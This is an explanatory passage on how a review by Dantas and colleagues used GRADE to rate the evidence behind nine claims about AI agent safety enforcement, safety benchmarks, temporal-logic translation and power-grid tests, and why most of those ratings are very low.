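In their review, Dantas and colleagues used GRADE, a system from medical research, to rate the evidence for nine main claims. They rated the evidence for seven of them very low, the lowest of four levels. This rating means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the published one, not that the claim is false.

Each claim's rating started at high and dropped one level for each kind of weakness in the evidence. All seven claims dropped three levels, for the same three reasons. The studies had limitations, such as unreleased code, a single family of models or no confidence intervals. The tests used narrow or simulated tasks that differ from real use. The evidence was also imprecise, usually because only one study supported the claim.

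The low rate of safe completion in *The Verifier Tax* is a typical example. It comes from a single study of simulated customer service, which gives no confidence intervals for its main figures. The grade also doesn't measure whether a claim is worded correctly. Dantas and colleagues list this claim as "Enforcement reduces SSR" (safe success rate), but the study's own figures show no reduction.

The evidence for the two remaining claims was rated moderate. The first claim is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a safety benchmark with 2,000 cases. The second is that language models write grammatically correct temporal logic more than 90% of the time. This is the best-supported claim about translation, but it only covers grammar, and the evidence for how often a translation keeps its meaning was rated very low.

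Even these ratings may be generous. GRADE normally starts observational studies at low, but Dantas and colleagues started at high because benchmarks have fixed tasks and automatic scoring. They advise readers who prefer the stricter start to lower every rating by one level. However, low is two levels below high, so the two moderate claims would also fall to very low. The review also could not assess publication bias, researchers' tendency to publish successes more often than failures.

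Other teams could raise the ratings by repeatedly running the same tasks with released code and fixed model versions, and reporting confidence intervals. Tests in realistic operating environments would help most with the narrowness of the tasks. This narrowness is a more serious problem for infrastructure than the ratings reflect, because none of the nine claims rests on a study of a power grid. The grid experiments have similar weaknesses. Most come from one team testing its own system on simulated networks, so under the same rules they would lose at least two levels and rate no higher than low.
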